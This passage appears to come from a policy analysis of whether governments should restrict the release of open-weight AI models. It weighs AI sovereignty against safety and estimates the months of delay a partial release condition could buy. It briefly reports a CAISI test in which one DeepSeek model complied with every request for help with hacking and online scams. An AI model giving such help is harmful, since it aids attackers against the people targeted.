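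CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what Beijing's draft means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and adapt AI without depending on a foreign government's permission. It describes the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. Countries that had planned to build on Chinese models could lose access to future versions, just as an American condition could cut them off from future versions of models trained on American chips.

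Many governments already build on weights published by other developers. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or public projects that started wholly or partly from Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen in June 2026, according to Lawfare. A small country can add its own language to a published model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Researchers also depend on published weights to examine a model's internal workings or to repeat an experiment after a company has withdrawn its service.

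The June order against Anthropic strengthened this objection. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes French President Emmanuel Macron warning at the G7 summit that the United States can "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A downloaded model can't be turned off this way. If Washington used its power over chips to stop new open releases as well, other governments would have more reason to distrust both American models and American chips.

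Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open models at home would give up leadership in them to other countries. This is especially relevant to a condition that bound Meta and Mistral but not Z.ai, because users would still want open models but would have fewer American and European ones to choose from.

Open weights don't make a country fully independent. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications, arguing that the supplier gives the weights away and sells the services around them, so the user still becomes dependent. A government that adapts Kimi K3 can keep its copy forever, but it has no claim on the next version.

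A condition could also exempt most open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. CNAS (2026) gives some support for this concern, reporting that in a test by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

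A narrower condition might require developers to test models before publishing them and to withhold only those that exceed a defined level of danger. Smaller states would keep nearly all the models they use today. An essay in Just Security favors a similar approach, basing each model's release on its risks, over export controls that try to keep public information from particular people. A government or an independent panel, like the one in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement, would have to judge the test results.

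### How much delay a partial condition could buy

If a condition binds only some developers, the public gets a given capability when the best unbound developer publishes it. The extra delay is therefore:

delay gained = gap of the best unbound open developer − gap of the best open developer overall

A developer's gap is the number of months by which its published models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. CAISI's estimates for individual models were longer. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, according to the National Law Review, and estimated a gap of about six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's results on a coding leaderboard suggest a shorter gap for Moonshot.

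The table's four-month figure for Moonshot is an assumption, and the figures for the other two developers come from CAISI. The table leaves out Xiaomi, Alibaba and all other developers.

| Developers that the condition binds | Best unbound developer | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Mistral | Moonshot (4 months behind) | None |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | Moonshot (4 months behind) | None |
| Moonshot | Z.ai (6 months behind) | 2 months |
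| Moonshot and Z.ai | DeepSeek (8 months behind) | 4 months |

These numbers are rough because different tests give different gaps, and one release can change the developers' order. If Xiaomi or Alibaba were only a few weeks behind Moonshot, binding Moonshot alone would gain only those weeks. Moonshot is the developer most clearly within reach of American suppliers, so two months is a fair guess at what a well-enforced condition could have gained in mid-2026, though it could easily have gained less.

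A developer that refuses the condition might still publish later, because it would lose American chips. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if computing power were all that mattered, but the measured gap is about six and a half months. It attributes much of the difference to distillation, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap. Losing chips would widen the gap again, though nobody has measured by how much, and a developer could partly compensate by copying more from closed American models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, but the companies behind the August letter rejected the charge that Kimi was built with stolen material.

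Two months could be useful against cyberattacks. A closed developer can give its model to the maintainers of widely used software, who can find and fix some flaws before attackers get an equivalent model. Two months would help much less against biological threats, because better screening, vaccines and hospital preparations take years.
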